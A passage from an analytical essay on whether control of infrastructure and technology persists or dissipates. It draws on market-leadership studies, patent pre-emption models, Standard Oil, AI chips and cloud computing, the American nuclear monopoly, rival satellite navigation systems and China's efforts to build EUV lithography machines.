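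Starting from the fifth year of the data, the benchmark predicted 14.7 overtakings in the next 15 years, with a 95 per cent range of 9.4 to 18.9. There were 11, which is fewer than predicted but within the range. With other starting years, the number was also usually below the prediction, and for two of the four it fell outside the range. Sutton also looked at 18 industries in which the two firms had drawn level at some point. The random walk implies an even chance of another crossing in the second half of the remaining years, so he expected nine industries to have one, but only five did. The published version, Sutton (2007), concludes that at least some industries have a bias towards longer leadership.

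Nine of the 11 overtakings came in the first five years and two in the next ten, whereas the benchmark predicted about eight in the first period and six or seven in the second. Some slowing is expected because narrow leads disappear early in any random process, but these leaders became safer than they would have by chance alone. With so few cases, this is only a hint that the hazard rate falls with time.

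New entrants did even worse than runners-up, and none overtook the leader in any of the 45 industries. The successful challengers were established firms, such as the photocopier maker that began in third place and caught up through better technology. This counts against the simplest form of the entry argument, though an entrant can force a leader to lower its prices without overtaking it.

Sutton doubts that any single mechanism explains the pattern. Cash register and margarine makers both introduced new products rapidly. Leadership in cash registers changed repeatedly as one firm after another gained a technical advantage, while margarine makers copied each other so quickly that their market shares barely moved. He regards the overall bias as an average over industries that work differently, and a different selection of industries might not show it.

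Kato and Honjo (2007), in *The persistence of market leadership*, found that Japanese market leaders kept their position for 20 years on average from 1975. Leadership was more likely to last in industries that needed a lot of capital or had legal cartels, and less likely to last where demand was volatile, imports were high or firms spent heavily on research. Most infrastructure needs a lot of capital, which favours persistence, but some of it also depends on fast-moving research.

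Leading American firms have become less likely to be displaced since 2000, according to *Declining Industrial Disruption* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2021). The paper measures the chance that one of an industry's top four firms by sales will drop out of the top four within four years. It attributes most of the decline to leading firms' spending on their own software, such as the systems Walmart and Amazon use to manage stock, and Bessen, Denk and colleagues think the relationship is causal. Rivals can't buy this software, and the gap in spending on it between the leaders and the next tier has grown sharply. Gaps in research spending, lobbying and acquisitions did not change when the displacement rate did.

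### Why an incumbent may outbid an entrant

Rather than wait for competitors to arrive, an incumbent may profit from keeping them out, as the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained in a 1982 paper. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year. A patent on a substitute product comes up for sale, and a rival that bought it could enter the market. Competition would lower prices, and each firm would earn 40. The patent is therefore worth 40 to the rival but 60 to the monopolist, whose earnings would otherwise fall from 100 to 40. The monopolist can bid 41, keep its monopoly and leave the patent unused.

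The monopolist outbids the rival because competition would reduce the total profit in the market, here from 100 to 80. The difference would go to customers, who aren't bidding. If the new product attracted enough extra customers for each firm to earn 55, the rival would outbid the monopolist, because it would gain 55 from entry while the monopolist would lose only 45.

Pre-emption also becomes expensive when rivals have several ways to enter. If either of two patents would let a rival in, the monopolist would have to buy both at about 41 each. That would leave it with 18, less than the 40 it would earn by letting a competitor in. A controller whose position depends on one scarce asset can therefore defend that position much more cheaply than one whose rivals have many ways to enter. Google's payments to Apple partly fit this pattern, because the iPhone had only one default search position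 to buy.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result depends on patents staying with whoever first wins them. If firms can sell them, an entrant that is better at research will win the race. In the example, an entrant that holds the patent can earn 40 by competing, while the monopolist would pay up to 60 for it. Both gain from a sale at 50, so customers still face a monopoly even though the entrant made the invention.

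### Why an incumbent may innovate too slowly

In 1962, Kenneth Arrow gave a reason to expect the opposite. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, explains it as a replacement effect. A monopolist that introduces a better technology loses the profit from its old one. If it earns 100 now and would earn 150 with a new process, it gains only 50, while an outsider that earns nothing now would gain 150.

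This doesn't quite answer Gilbert and Newbery, because the monopolist may lose its 100 if another firm gets the invention. Suppose the new process is so good that the old one can no longer compete, which Arrow called a drastic innovation. Either firm would then earn 150 if it won and nothing if it lost, so the monopolist no longer has a reason to outbid its rival.

An incumbent can gain less than a challenger from inventing sooner, because the invention replaces profits it already earns. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, modelled research in which spending more makes an early success more likely but never certain. If the incumbent earns 100 a year until someone succeeds, the challenger earns nothing until then, and the invention would earn either of them 150 a year, succeeding a year sooner gains the incumbent 50 and the challenger 150. Reinganum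 found that the incumbent spends less than the challenger and gets the patent less than half the time.

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, an incumbent that spends enough is certain to win. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* observes that in such a model even a tiny advantage lets the leader deter its rivals while behaving like a monopolist. Gilbert and Newbery's result is most convincing for assets that firms can identify and buy, such as a company, a site or a default position on a phone, while Reinganum's is more convincing for research with unpredictable outcomes. Rocket launch fits the second case, since the reusable rocket came from SpaceX rather than the incumbent, United Launch Alliance.

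A large incumbent has a further advantage when an invention reduces costs. If a new process saves $1 per unit and firms can't license it to others, a firm that makes 10 million units saves $10 million, while one that makes a million saves only $1 million. Gilbert finds modest evidence that large businesses profit more from such improvements. For new products, he finds little evidence that monopoly encourages innovation and some evidence that competition is better for it. Challengers should therefore have a better chance if they offer a different product than if they try to make the same one more cheaply than an incumbent with far higher output.

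### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in 1870 to refine crude oil, mainly into kerosene for lamps. Within about ten years it controlled roughly 90 per cent of American refining. It obtained secret discounts from railways and bought most of its competitors. The economist John McGee argued in 1958 that Standard usually preferred buying rivals to ruining them with low prices, because as the largest seller it would have lost the most from cutting prices. Buying rivals also had a drawback, because some refiners reportedly sold out to Standard and then built another plant to sell to it.

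A refinery was fairly cheap to build, but it was useless without a way to bring in crude oil. In 1879 independent producers opened the Tidewater pipeline across the mountains of Pennsylvania to get around Standard's arrangements with the railways. Standard responded by building its own pipelines and buying shares in Tidewater. In 1883 the two companies agreed to divide the business, with 11.5 per cent going to Tidewater. The new pipeline worked, but the agreement removed most of the competition that entry should have brought.

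Standard's dominance lasted until new oilfields opened in places where it was weak. In January 1901 drillers struck oil at Spindletop in Texas, and large fields followed in Oklahoma and elsewhere. Companies such as Gulf and Texaco built their own wells, pipelines and refineries there. Demand was also changing, as electric light replaced kerosene lamps while ships, factories and cars needed other fuels. Standard's share of American refining capacity fell from about 82 per cent in 1899 to 70 per cent in 1906, when the federal government sued to break it up, and to 64 per cent in 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered it split into 34 companies.

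People who expect control to dissipate point out that two-thirds of this decline happened before the federal suit. Even with its money and pipelines, Standard could not stop rivals from drilling in Texas. Pre-emption had worked while oil came mainly from one region, but became too expensive once it came from many, much as in the two-patent example.

However, Standard had kept more than 80 per cent of refining for about 20 years, and it still had nearly two-thirds after a decade of strong competition. Because the market was growing, it refined more oil in 1911 than in 1899. If its share had kept falling by about 1.5 points a year, it would have reached half around 1920. Its share also fell partly because the new oil happened to be in Texas, where the company was cautious about investing because the state had already expelled one of its affiliates under state antitrust law.

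The evidence favours the first group on whether entry can break up control without a court-ordered dissolution, but the second group on how soon this happens, because the decline depended on changes in where oil came from and what people used it for. If the new fields had been in Pennsylvania, Standard might well have bought them.

### AI models, cloud computing and chips

In the oil business, thousands of drillers competed, and many made or lost fortunes within a few years, while most of their oil had to pass through one company's pipelines. AI has a similar structure. A company that offers an AI model needs many specialised chips, which it usually rents from a cloud computing company that owns the data centres. The amount of competition can differ greatly between models, chips and cloud computing.

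Competition among AI models is intense. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in 2026 that the leading model changed frequently and that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind closed ones. The gap was similar in an earlier case. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published an open model with similar results in mathematics and programming four months later, in January 2025.

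A lead that lasts four months is hard to turn into lasting profit. If a model costs $2 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month after running costs, its developer only just recovers the $2 billion in the four months before a free model of similar quality appears. The developer may still keep customers who are used to its products, so the company with the largest market share may not have the best test results. Open models help users more than a change of leader does, because a developer can't withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded, although the user still needs chips to run it.

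The chip layer has been far more concentrated. In its financial year to January 2025, the American company Nvidia sold about $100 billion of computing products for data centres, most of them for AI. Its nearest direct competitor, AMD, sold a little over $5 billion of AI chips in 2024. Nvidia's gross margin was 75 per cent, so its products cost about a quarter of their sale price to make. Its advantage comes partly from software. Programmers have written AI code for its CUDA platform since 2007, and moving that code to other chips takes work.

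Cloud computing lies somewhere in between. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that in mid-2025 Amazon had about 30 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. Amazon started its cloud business in 2006 and was still the largest supplier almost 20 years later. These market shares cover all cloud services, so they are only a rough guide to who supplies computing for AI, a market in which smaller specialists have also grown quickly.

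Rapid turnover among models does little to weaken the firms in the layers beneath them, because challengers buy from those firms too. Suppose five developers each spend $10 billion a year on chips from one supplier. The supplier sells $50 billion worth of chips a year even if the leading developer changes every few months. If a sixth developer enters and spends the same amount, the supplier's sales rise to $60 billion. In Mueller's model, $\alpha$ could be close to zero for the developers and large for the supplier, even though both belong to the same industry.

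Investors briefly expected cheaper training to reduce developers' need for chips. On 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek said it had trained its models at low cost, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Yet Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2025 were $51 billion, up from $31 billion a year earlier. DeepSeek had itself used Nvidia chips. Cheaper models can reduce demand for chips only if people don't respond by using the models much more.

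Competition could still reach the chip layer if the largest customers design their own chips. A company that spends $20 billion a year on chips with a 75 per cent gross margin pays about $15 billion more than they cost to manufacture, which would cover the design of a rival chip many times over. A start-up that spends $20 million a year does not have that option. Google has used AI chips of its own design since 2015, and in October 2025 the AI developer Anthropic announced a plan to use up to a million of them. Amazon and Microsoft also design AI chips. Export controls and the small number of companies that can manufacture advanced chips limit this kind of entry too, but a large buyer can at least avoid paying Nvidia's margin.

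The three firms best able to disperse control over AI chips are therefore the three leading cloud providers. They also own stakes in leading AI developers (Microsoft in OpenAI, Amazon and Google in Anthropic), so they can profit from a new model that displaces an old one. If their chips succeed, start-ups will have more kinds of chip to choose from but may have to rent them from these same three companies.

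## When security rivals build their own: nuclear weapons, satellite navigation and chips

Russia, the European Union and China each have their own satellite navigation system, even though the signal from the American Global Positioning System (GPS) is free. No company would launch a system to compete with a free signal, but a government has to worry about what happens to the whole country if a rival cuts it off. Governments laid rival telegraph cables for similar reasons, and China's payment network CIPS partly protects the country against exclusion from SWIFT.

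States are also harder to buy off than companies. Standard Oil could buy a stake in a competing pipeline, and Google can outbid rivals to be the default search engine on a phone, but the United States can't buy China's space programme.

### When a duplicate is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the chance in a given year that the controller cuts a country off, $L$ the loss this would cause, and $C$ the yearly cost of building and running a duplicate. If the duplicate would prevent the whole loss, it is worth having when

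$$pL > C$$

Suppose being cut off from a foreign system would cost a country $50 billion, and a duplicate costs $1 billion a year. The duplicate breaks even if the yearly chance of a cut-off is 2 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 0.5 per cent expects to lose only $250 million a year, so it relies on the foreign system.

A single threat can change whether a country should build its own system. Suppose the government sees a 96 per cent chance that the controller is reliable, with a yearly cut-off risk of only 0.1 per cent, and a 4 per cent chance that it is ready to use its power, with a yearly risk of 10 per cent. The weighted average is the 0.5 per cent above. The controller then threatens a cut-off during a dispute. If a ready controller would make such a threat half the time and a reliable one only 2 per cent of the time, the probability that this controller is ready rises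 from 4 to 51 per cent. The yearly risk rises to about 5 per cent and the expected loss to about $2.6 billion, so the country should now build, even though it has not been cut off.

The controller can try to make the duplicate more expensive, for instance by refusing to sell the tools for building it. But refusing is further evidence that the controller will use its power. If the refusal raised the cost of the duplicate to $4 billion a year and the perceived risk to 10 per cent, the expected loss would be $5 billion and the country would still build.

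The rule also explains why few countries have duplicates. A navigation system costs about the same whoever builds it, while the loss from a cut-off grows with the size of the economy. A country that would lose $1 billion, a fiftieth of the loss in the example, wouldn't pay $1 billion a year for a duplicate even if a cut-off were nearly certain.

If a duplicate takes ten years to build and the risk of a cut-off is 5 per cent a year, there is a 40 per cent chance of at least one cut-off before it is ready. A government that waits for proof of danger may therefore start too late. A poor duplicate prevents only part of the loss, so only that part counts as a benefit of building it.

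### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is one of the clearest tests of whether a country can make a temporary lead permanent, although the bomb isn't infrastructure. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 and was the only country to have one until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949.

American officials disagreed widely about how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought it might need as long as 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw the project for the government, had warned in September 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. In July 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. It repeated that estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, even though an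 American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion.

Groves's optimism rested partly on uranium. He had tried to corner the world supply during the war, and an Anglo-American trust secured the output of the richest known mine, in the Belgian Congo. He believed that the Soviet Union had little good ore. But Soviet teams took more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide from defeated Germany, and the government then mined poorer ores in Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Buying up the best ore failed because there were too many other sources and the Soviet government was willing to use them whatever the cost. Standard Oil's pre-emption failed for much the same reason after the Texas discoveries.

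Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building an atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and chemical plants to produce the plutonium. Soviet physicists also had their own design, lighter and more powerful than the copy, which they tested in 1951. Without the spies, the American monopoly would probably have ended around 1950 or 1951.

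The United States made one formal attempt to stop the spread of the bomb. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. The authority would have inspectors in every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violation. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and settle how to inspect each other afterwards.

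The order mattered because either side would have been worse off if the process had stopped halfway. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have halted its programme and admitted inspectors while the United States still had its bombs and the knowledge to make more. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building any. In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet agreement to go further and never got it. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, so he might well have refused any plan that stopped him from finishing it.

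If the plan had worked, a single international authority would have taken over the monopoly. This turnover of control would have been unusual because the controller proposed it.

A more brutal option was to attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before it had a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among those who argued for threatening war. But the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers chaired by General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself bring surrender or seriously hinder a Soviet advance into western Europe. The United States also knew too little about the Soviet bomb plants to be confident of destroying them. Many officials thought an unprovoked attack was wrong, and those who trusted the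 CIA's estimate thought they had four more years to decide.

The end of the American nuclear monopoly supports the view that control dissipates, since the Soviet Union built its own bomb within four years despite an attempt to corner the supply of uranium. But it is weaker evidence about technological leads in general. The United States held back partly because it had few bombs, poor intelligence and allies within reach of the Soviet army. A leading country without those problems might choose differently, and it is unknown what American officials would have done with 500 bombs in 1946.

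The monopoly also shows how cutting off an ally can turn it into a competitor. British scientists had helped to build the bomb, but in August 1946 Congress passed a law that ended nearly all nuclear cooperation with other countries. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build their own bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. They also wanted Britain to remain a great power, so the law was probably not the only cause. Control has not dispersed very far, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than 80 years after the first test.

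### GPS and its rivals

A navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver calculates its location from small differences in the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Since the receiver doesn't transmit anything to the satellites, the operator doesn't know who is using the civilian signal and can't cut off a single user. But the operator can degrade the signal for everyone, jam it over a region, or reserve a better, encrypted signal for its own forces.

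The US Defense Department started GPS in 1973 and launched the first satellite in 1978. President Reagan offered the civilian signal to the world in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace. But the military made that signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres, so that enemies couldn't use it to aim weapons. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and typical errors fell to 20 metres or less.

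The United States lost little by ending the deliberate error in GPS signals. Users could already remove much of it with corrections from ground stations, some of which the US Coast Guard operated. Clinton also announced that the military had shown it could deny the signal over a particular region. The change made GPS more attractive just after the European Commission had proposed a competing system, Galileo, in 1999. Fear of losing users gives a controller a reason to offer better terms, although it was only one of several motives here.

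The rivals did not stop building.

| System | Controller | Worldwide service | Rough cost | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | United States | 1995 | More than $10 billion by completion | Navigation for American forces |
| GLONASS | Soviet Union, then Russia | 1995–96, lost soon after, regained in 2011 | About $5 billion for 2001–11 | Navigation for Soviet forces, later independence from GPS |
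| Galileo | European Union | Initial service in 2016 | About €10 billion | Civilian control and a share of the industry |
| BeiDou | China | 2020 | About $10 billion by press estimates | National security and independence from GPS |

The cost figures cover different periods and tasks, so they show only that each system cost billions. Russia's experience also shows that a country can build its own system and then lose most of it. The Soviet Union launched the first GLONASS satellite in 1982 and Russia completed the constellation in 1995, but it couldn't afford replacements during its economic crisis. By 2001 only about half a dozen satellites were working. The revived programme took about a third of the Russian space agency's budget in 2010.

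Europe had much less reason to fear an American cut-off, and its stated reasons for building its own system, Galileo, were as much about status and industry as about security. President Chirac of France said in 2001 that without Galileo Europe would become a vassal, first in science and technology and then in its economy. The US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to NATO governments that Galileo's planned signals could interfere with military ones. If the two overlapped, the United States couldn't jam Galileo without also jamming its own military signals. In 2004 the two sides agreed to keep the signals apart, so Europe got its system and the United States could still jam it in a war.

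China first tried to share Europe's system, Galileo, and promised it €200 million in 2003. Its partners kept it away from the sensitive parts, and China put its effort into BeiDou instead. Chinese accounts often trace BeiDou to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. Years later, a retired colonel told a Hong Kong newspaper that China had lost track of two missiles because the United States had disrupted GPS. Little public evidence supports this claim, but the decision rule depends only on whether Chinese leaders thought the United States could disrupt GPS in this way.

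Satellite navigation is one of the clearest cases of dispersion. An ordinary phone now uses all four systems and can switch between them without anyone's consent. When most of Galileo failed for nearly a week in July 2019, receivers that also used GPS kept working. Turning off GPS would no longer allow the United States to stop a Chinese missile from navigating.

Alternatives were easier to establish in satellite navigation than in payments, for two reasons. Positioning has almost no network effect, because a phone finds its position equally well whether or not anyone else uses the same satellites. Adding a second system also costs the user very little, since one cheap chip can receive all the signals. Even so, BeiDou was not completed until 25 years after GPS.

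### Why some systems are harder to copy

The rule compares the cost of a duplicate with the danger of going without, but it assumes that a country willing to pay can build one. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explains the spread of military innovations by two barriers, financial cost and the need for organisational change. An armed force may have to change how it recruits, trains and fights.

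According to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, nuclear weapons are expensive but require fairly little reorganisation. A state can pay for them gradually, even a crude bomb makes it powerful, and the cost falls as more scientists learn the necessary skills. Aircraft carriers are expensive and also require extensive reorganisation, so most navies have given up on them and bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten other countries' carriers. Like nuclear weapons, satellite navigation costs billions but lets an army work much as before.

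An established power can also find reorganisation harder than its challenger does. HMS Dreadnought, which Britain launched in 1906, was so much better than earlier battleships that it made them obsolete in every navy. Germany gained because it had fewer old ships to replace.

The organisational barrier is harder to test than the financial one. Horowitz uses a group's age to measure how hard it is for the group to reorganise, and so to explain why some terrorist groups adopted suicide bombing and others did not. Gilli and Gilli (2015) dispute this measure in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*. If the measure is wrong, Horowitz's theory may only appear to fit that case. The objection weakens his account of nuclear weapons less, because cost is the main barrier there and budgets measure it more directly.

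In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, the same two political scientists, Gilli and Gilli (2019), pose a larger challenge. They argue that advanced weapons have become so complex that money and stolen plans are no longer enough to build them. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Its makers now need specialised laboratories, machine tools and staff that they can't simply borrow from civilian industry. In the First World War, by contrast, car makers switched to making aircraft engines.

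Much of the knowledge is also tacit: people learn it from experience and can't fully write it down. The United States itself forgot how to make Fogbank, the code name for a material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records from the 1980s and almost all the experienced staff had left. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million. The knowledge is also spread across whole organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a spy or defector can take only a small part of their combined knowledge.

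Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers. Germany matched the Dreadnought within three to five years, although it had little experience of building warships and its navy ignored early intelligence about the design. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with much greater advantages. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth aircraft, and it spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015. China commissioned the fighter, the J-20, in 2017, but it still had weaker engines than the American F-22 and was easier to detect.

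Copying didn't save much money either. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and describe the saving as 14 to 20 per cent. At those prices the saving is 16 to 30 per cent, which is still modest for an inferior aircraft.

Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth Seeking Military Technological Superiority* (2019), Robert Farley, who writes on military technology, accepted the argument for the most advanced systems but objected that many of the weapons people worry about, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that some parts allow almost no error. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is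 too high for a single-engine fighter. If that were the chance per flight, an aircraft flying 200 times a year would have an 18 per cent chance of engine failure within the year.

Both sides can be right, because they set different standards for success. An air force needs a fighter nearly as good as its opponent's to win in air combat, but a country that fears losing access to a foreign system needs only a duplicate that works well enough, which is far easier to achieve. BeiDou would have been useful to China even if it had been somewhat less accurate than GPS.

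The J-20 has also improved since 2019. According to The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter Might Be a Flying 'Paper Tiger'*, China has fitted it with the WS-15, the Chinese engine it had lacked. 19FortyFive's *Why China’s Upgraded J-20 Is Dangerous But Not a Game-Changer* describes a further shift to that engine in the next upgrade but says this probably won't alter the balance in the air. Gilli and Gilli claimed only that China couldn't catch up quickly and cheaply, not that it never would. The J-20 got its intended engine more than 20 years after the programme began, which fits that claim but fits less well with any hope that the American lead is permanent. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, warned that China might match American technology as the Soviet Union never could.

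### The machines that print chips

Chip-making tests these theories on something closer to infrastructure. A chip factory coats a silicon disc, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it and etches the pattern into the material underneath. It repeats this for dozens of layers. Lithography machines project the patterns, and light of shorter wavelengths can print finer ones. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced work, called immersion machines, use light of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres.

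That light is hard to produce and easily absorbed. In an EUV machine, a laser strikes tens of thousands of tin droplets a second and turns each one into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even a very good mirror absorbs about 30 per cent of the light. After ten mirrors, less than 3 per cent is left, so a weak source makes the machine too slow for a factory.

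Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. Each costs about $250 million, according to Babel's Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on research over 17 years. It built on work by American national laboratories, gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and received money from its largest customers, Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that had once led the industry, dropped out. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 to a handful of buyers. A second company would have to spend a similar sum over many years for a share of that small market.

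ASML's position gave the United States a chokepoint that no American company owned. The machines contain American parts, including a light source from a San Diego firm that ASML bought in 2013, so American export law can apply to them. Washington began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block EUV sales to China, Jacobs recounts in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV machine there. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and a wide range of chipmaking tools. Japan and the Netherlands added controls on the better immersion DUV machines in 2023.

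China is already cut off from EUV machines, so under the decision rule, it should build its own as long as the yearly loss from doing without them exceeds the yearly cost of building them. It has started, but its projects are at very different stages.

| Technology | Stage in China by late 2026 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light source | Prototypes | Test use at most |
| Complete EUV machine | Prototype that produces light | No working chips reported |
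| Immersion DUV machine | Early production | About 5 machines in 2026, about 20 planned for 2027 |
| Advanced chips | Production on imported DUV machines | Phone and AI chips, at higher cost |

A secret project in Shenzhen finished a complete prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Jacobs, citing Reuters, reports that former ASML engineers reverse-engineered parts of the company's machines and that the project bought old components second-hand. The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. NDTV Profit's *How The Extra Ultravoilet Lithographic Machine Became China’s Project Manhattan?* adds that experts think full production might take even longer.

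The project partly supports both sides of the argument about copying. It needed engineers who had worked at ASML, as one would expect if the knowledge is tacit, and the Chinese mirrors remain less precise than Zeiss's. But China recruited enough of the right people to reach, by early 2025, a stage that ASML's chief executive said in April of that year was still "many, many years" away. Producing the light is an early step, however. ASML supplied its first experimental EUV machines to research centres in 2006, and factories didn't mass-produce chips with the technology until 2019.

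A light source alone is even further from a factory machine. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* described a source from Langdao Silex with a claimed power of more than 15 watts. Langdao showed it at a trade fair without switching it on and may need three to five more years to commercialise it. ASML began using 250-watt-class sources in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. The real gap is probably wider, because Langdao appears to measure its light at the plasma, while ASML measures it further along, after some of it has been lost.

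China has gone further with the older technology, immersion DUV. Its domestic machines have moved beyond prototypes towards limited commercial use, according to Li's July report, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026). Planned output is about 5 machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, so even 20 would be only 15 per cent of that number. The Chinese machines are also less reliable and depend on foreign components, mostly from Japan. Japan could therefore still hold up production, and China would have replaced its dependence on foreign machines with dependence on foreign components.

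China is stronger in other kinds of chip-making equipment. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and thin-film deposition machines. This is a weak comparison because KLA mainly makes inspection equipment, but China's difficulty does seem to lie mostly in lithography.

### Making do without EUV

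Chinese factories already make fairly advanced chips with imported DUV machines. They split a fine pattern into several coarser ones and print these one after another, a technique called multiple patterning. The chip in Huawei's 2023 phone, the Mate 60 Pro, was made with a 7-nanometre-class process, and a later Huawei chip approached the density of 5-nanometre processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*. These labels name generations of technology and no longer measure any particular part of the chip. TSMC's and Samsung's leading processes remained ahead.

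Multiple patterning costs more as the patterns get finer. Chris Mack, a lithography expert, told Tom's Hardware that three DUV exposures cost about the same as one EUV exposure, but that EUV is cheaper once it replaces four. More exposures also mean more chances for error, because each pattern has to line up with the ones beneath it.

If a chip has 15 critical layers and every exposure spoils 1 per cent of the chips, 86 per cent survive with one EUV exposure per layer, but only 55 per cent survive with four DUV exposures per layer. Each good chip made with DUV then costs the factory 57 per cent more, even if the extra exposures are free. Designers can leave more space around each feature to reduce errors, but this makes the chips larger, so fewer fit on a wafer.

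A government may accept such costs for military equipment or a national champion, but they limit how many chips a country can make. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked. Still, Anthropic alone planned to use up to one million Google chips, five times as many. Later in 2025 the research firm TechInsights found parts made by TSMC in some of Huawei's AI chips, so Huawei's output was higher than what China could have made by itself.

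The controls have clearly slowed China, but they have also led Chinese chipmakers to buy domestic tools they would once have rejected. A chipmaker that can buy the best machines from ASML has little reason to test unreliable Chinese ones, and without those tests Chinese toolmakers can't learn what to fix. The Vanguard USA reports that ASML's finance chief thinks the MATCH Act, a proposed American law, would push China further towards building its own tools. ASML has a financial interest in this argument because it earns a lot from selling older machines to China, but the nuclear and navigation cases support his view.

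Duplicating the whole supply chain would protect China from a cut-off, but its chips might still be worse than those of the leaders, who continue to improve. If China reaches the 2026 standard in 2032, it can run its economy and its weapons on those chips, while users elsewhere may have much better ones. Whether this ends American control depends on what the chips are for. A missile or a power grid can run on old chips, but they may not be enough for a company competing to train the largest AI models.

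### Countries that stay dependent

Security rivalry limits a controller only if somebody is willing and able to build a duplicate. Allies are often unwilling. Horowitz points out that many states that could have built nuclear weapons have instead relied on American protection and accepted the obligations of an alliance. Japan and Germany have seen too little risk of the United States abandoning them to justify the cost and political trouble of a bomb. Japan has also launched navigation satellites, but they mainly improve GPS over its own territory. Allies hold back only as long as they trust the United States. France, for example, pressed ahead with its own bomb after the United States turned against it over Suez in 1956.

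Other countries want to build their own technology but lack the means. *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter* notes that the United States, Russia, France, Britain and a few others have developed their own jet fighters, while many other national programmes failed and their governments bought from abroad. Buyers may be able to choose among several exporters, which often protects them better than a poor fighter of their own would. Buyers of EUV machines don't have that choice because there is only one exporter.

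The leader can also block the attempt. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops. When Washington found out, it threatened to reconsider the whole security relationship, and in 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant that could have extracted plutonium. The United States could do this because South Korea needed the remaining American troops more than a bomb, whereas Washington had nothing comparable to withhold from Stalin.

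## When a competing system makes the old one matter less: telegraph cables, radio and satellites

The Soviet bomb and China's BeiDou satellites do the same job as the American originals in much the same way. Control can also lose value when a different technology does the job. The controller keeps its cables or satellites, and nobody has copied them, but users no longer have to use them.

### Why a substitute does more than a second supplier

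Suppose a merchant in London would pay up to 30 shillings to send a message to Sydney without waiting weeks for a ship. A company with the only telegraph cable can charge him almost 30. If a second company lays a cable, the price may fall at first. But both companies have spent heavily on their cables and would lose from a price war, so they may well agree to charge 20.

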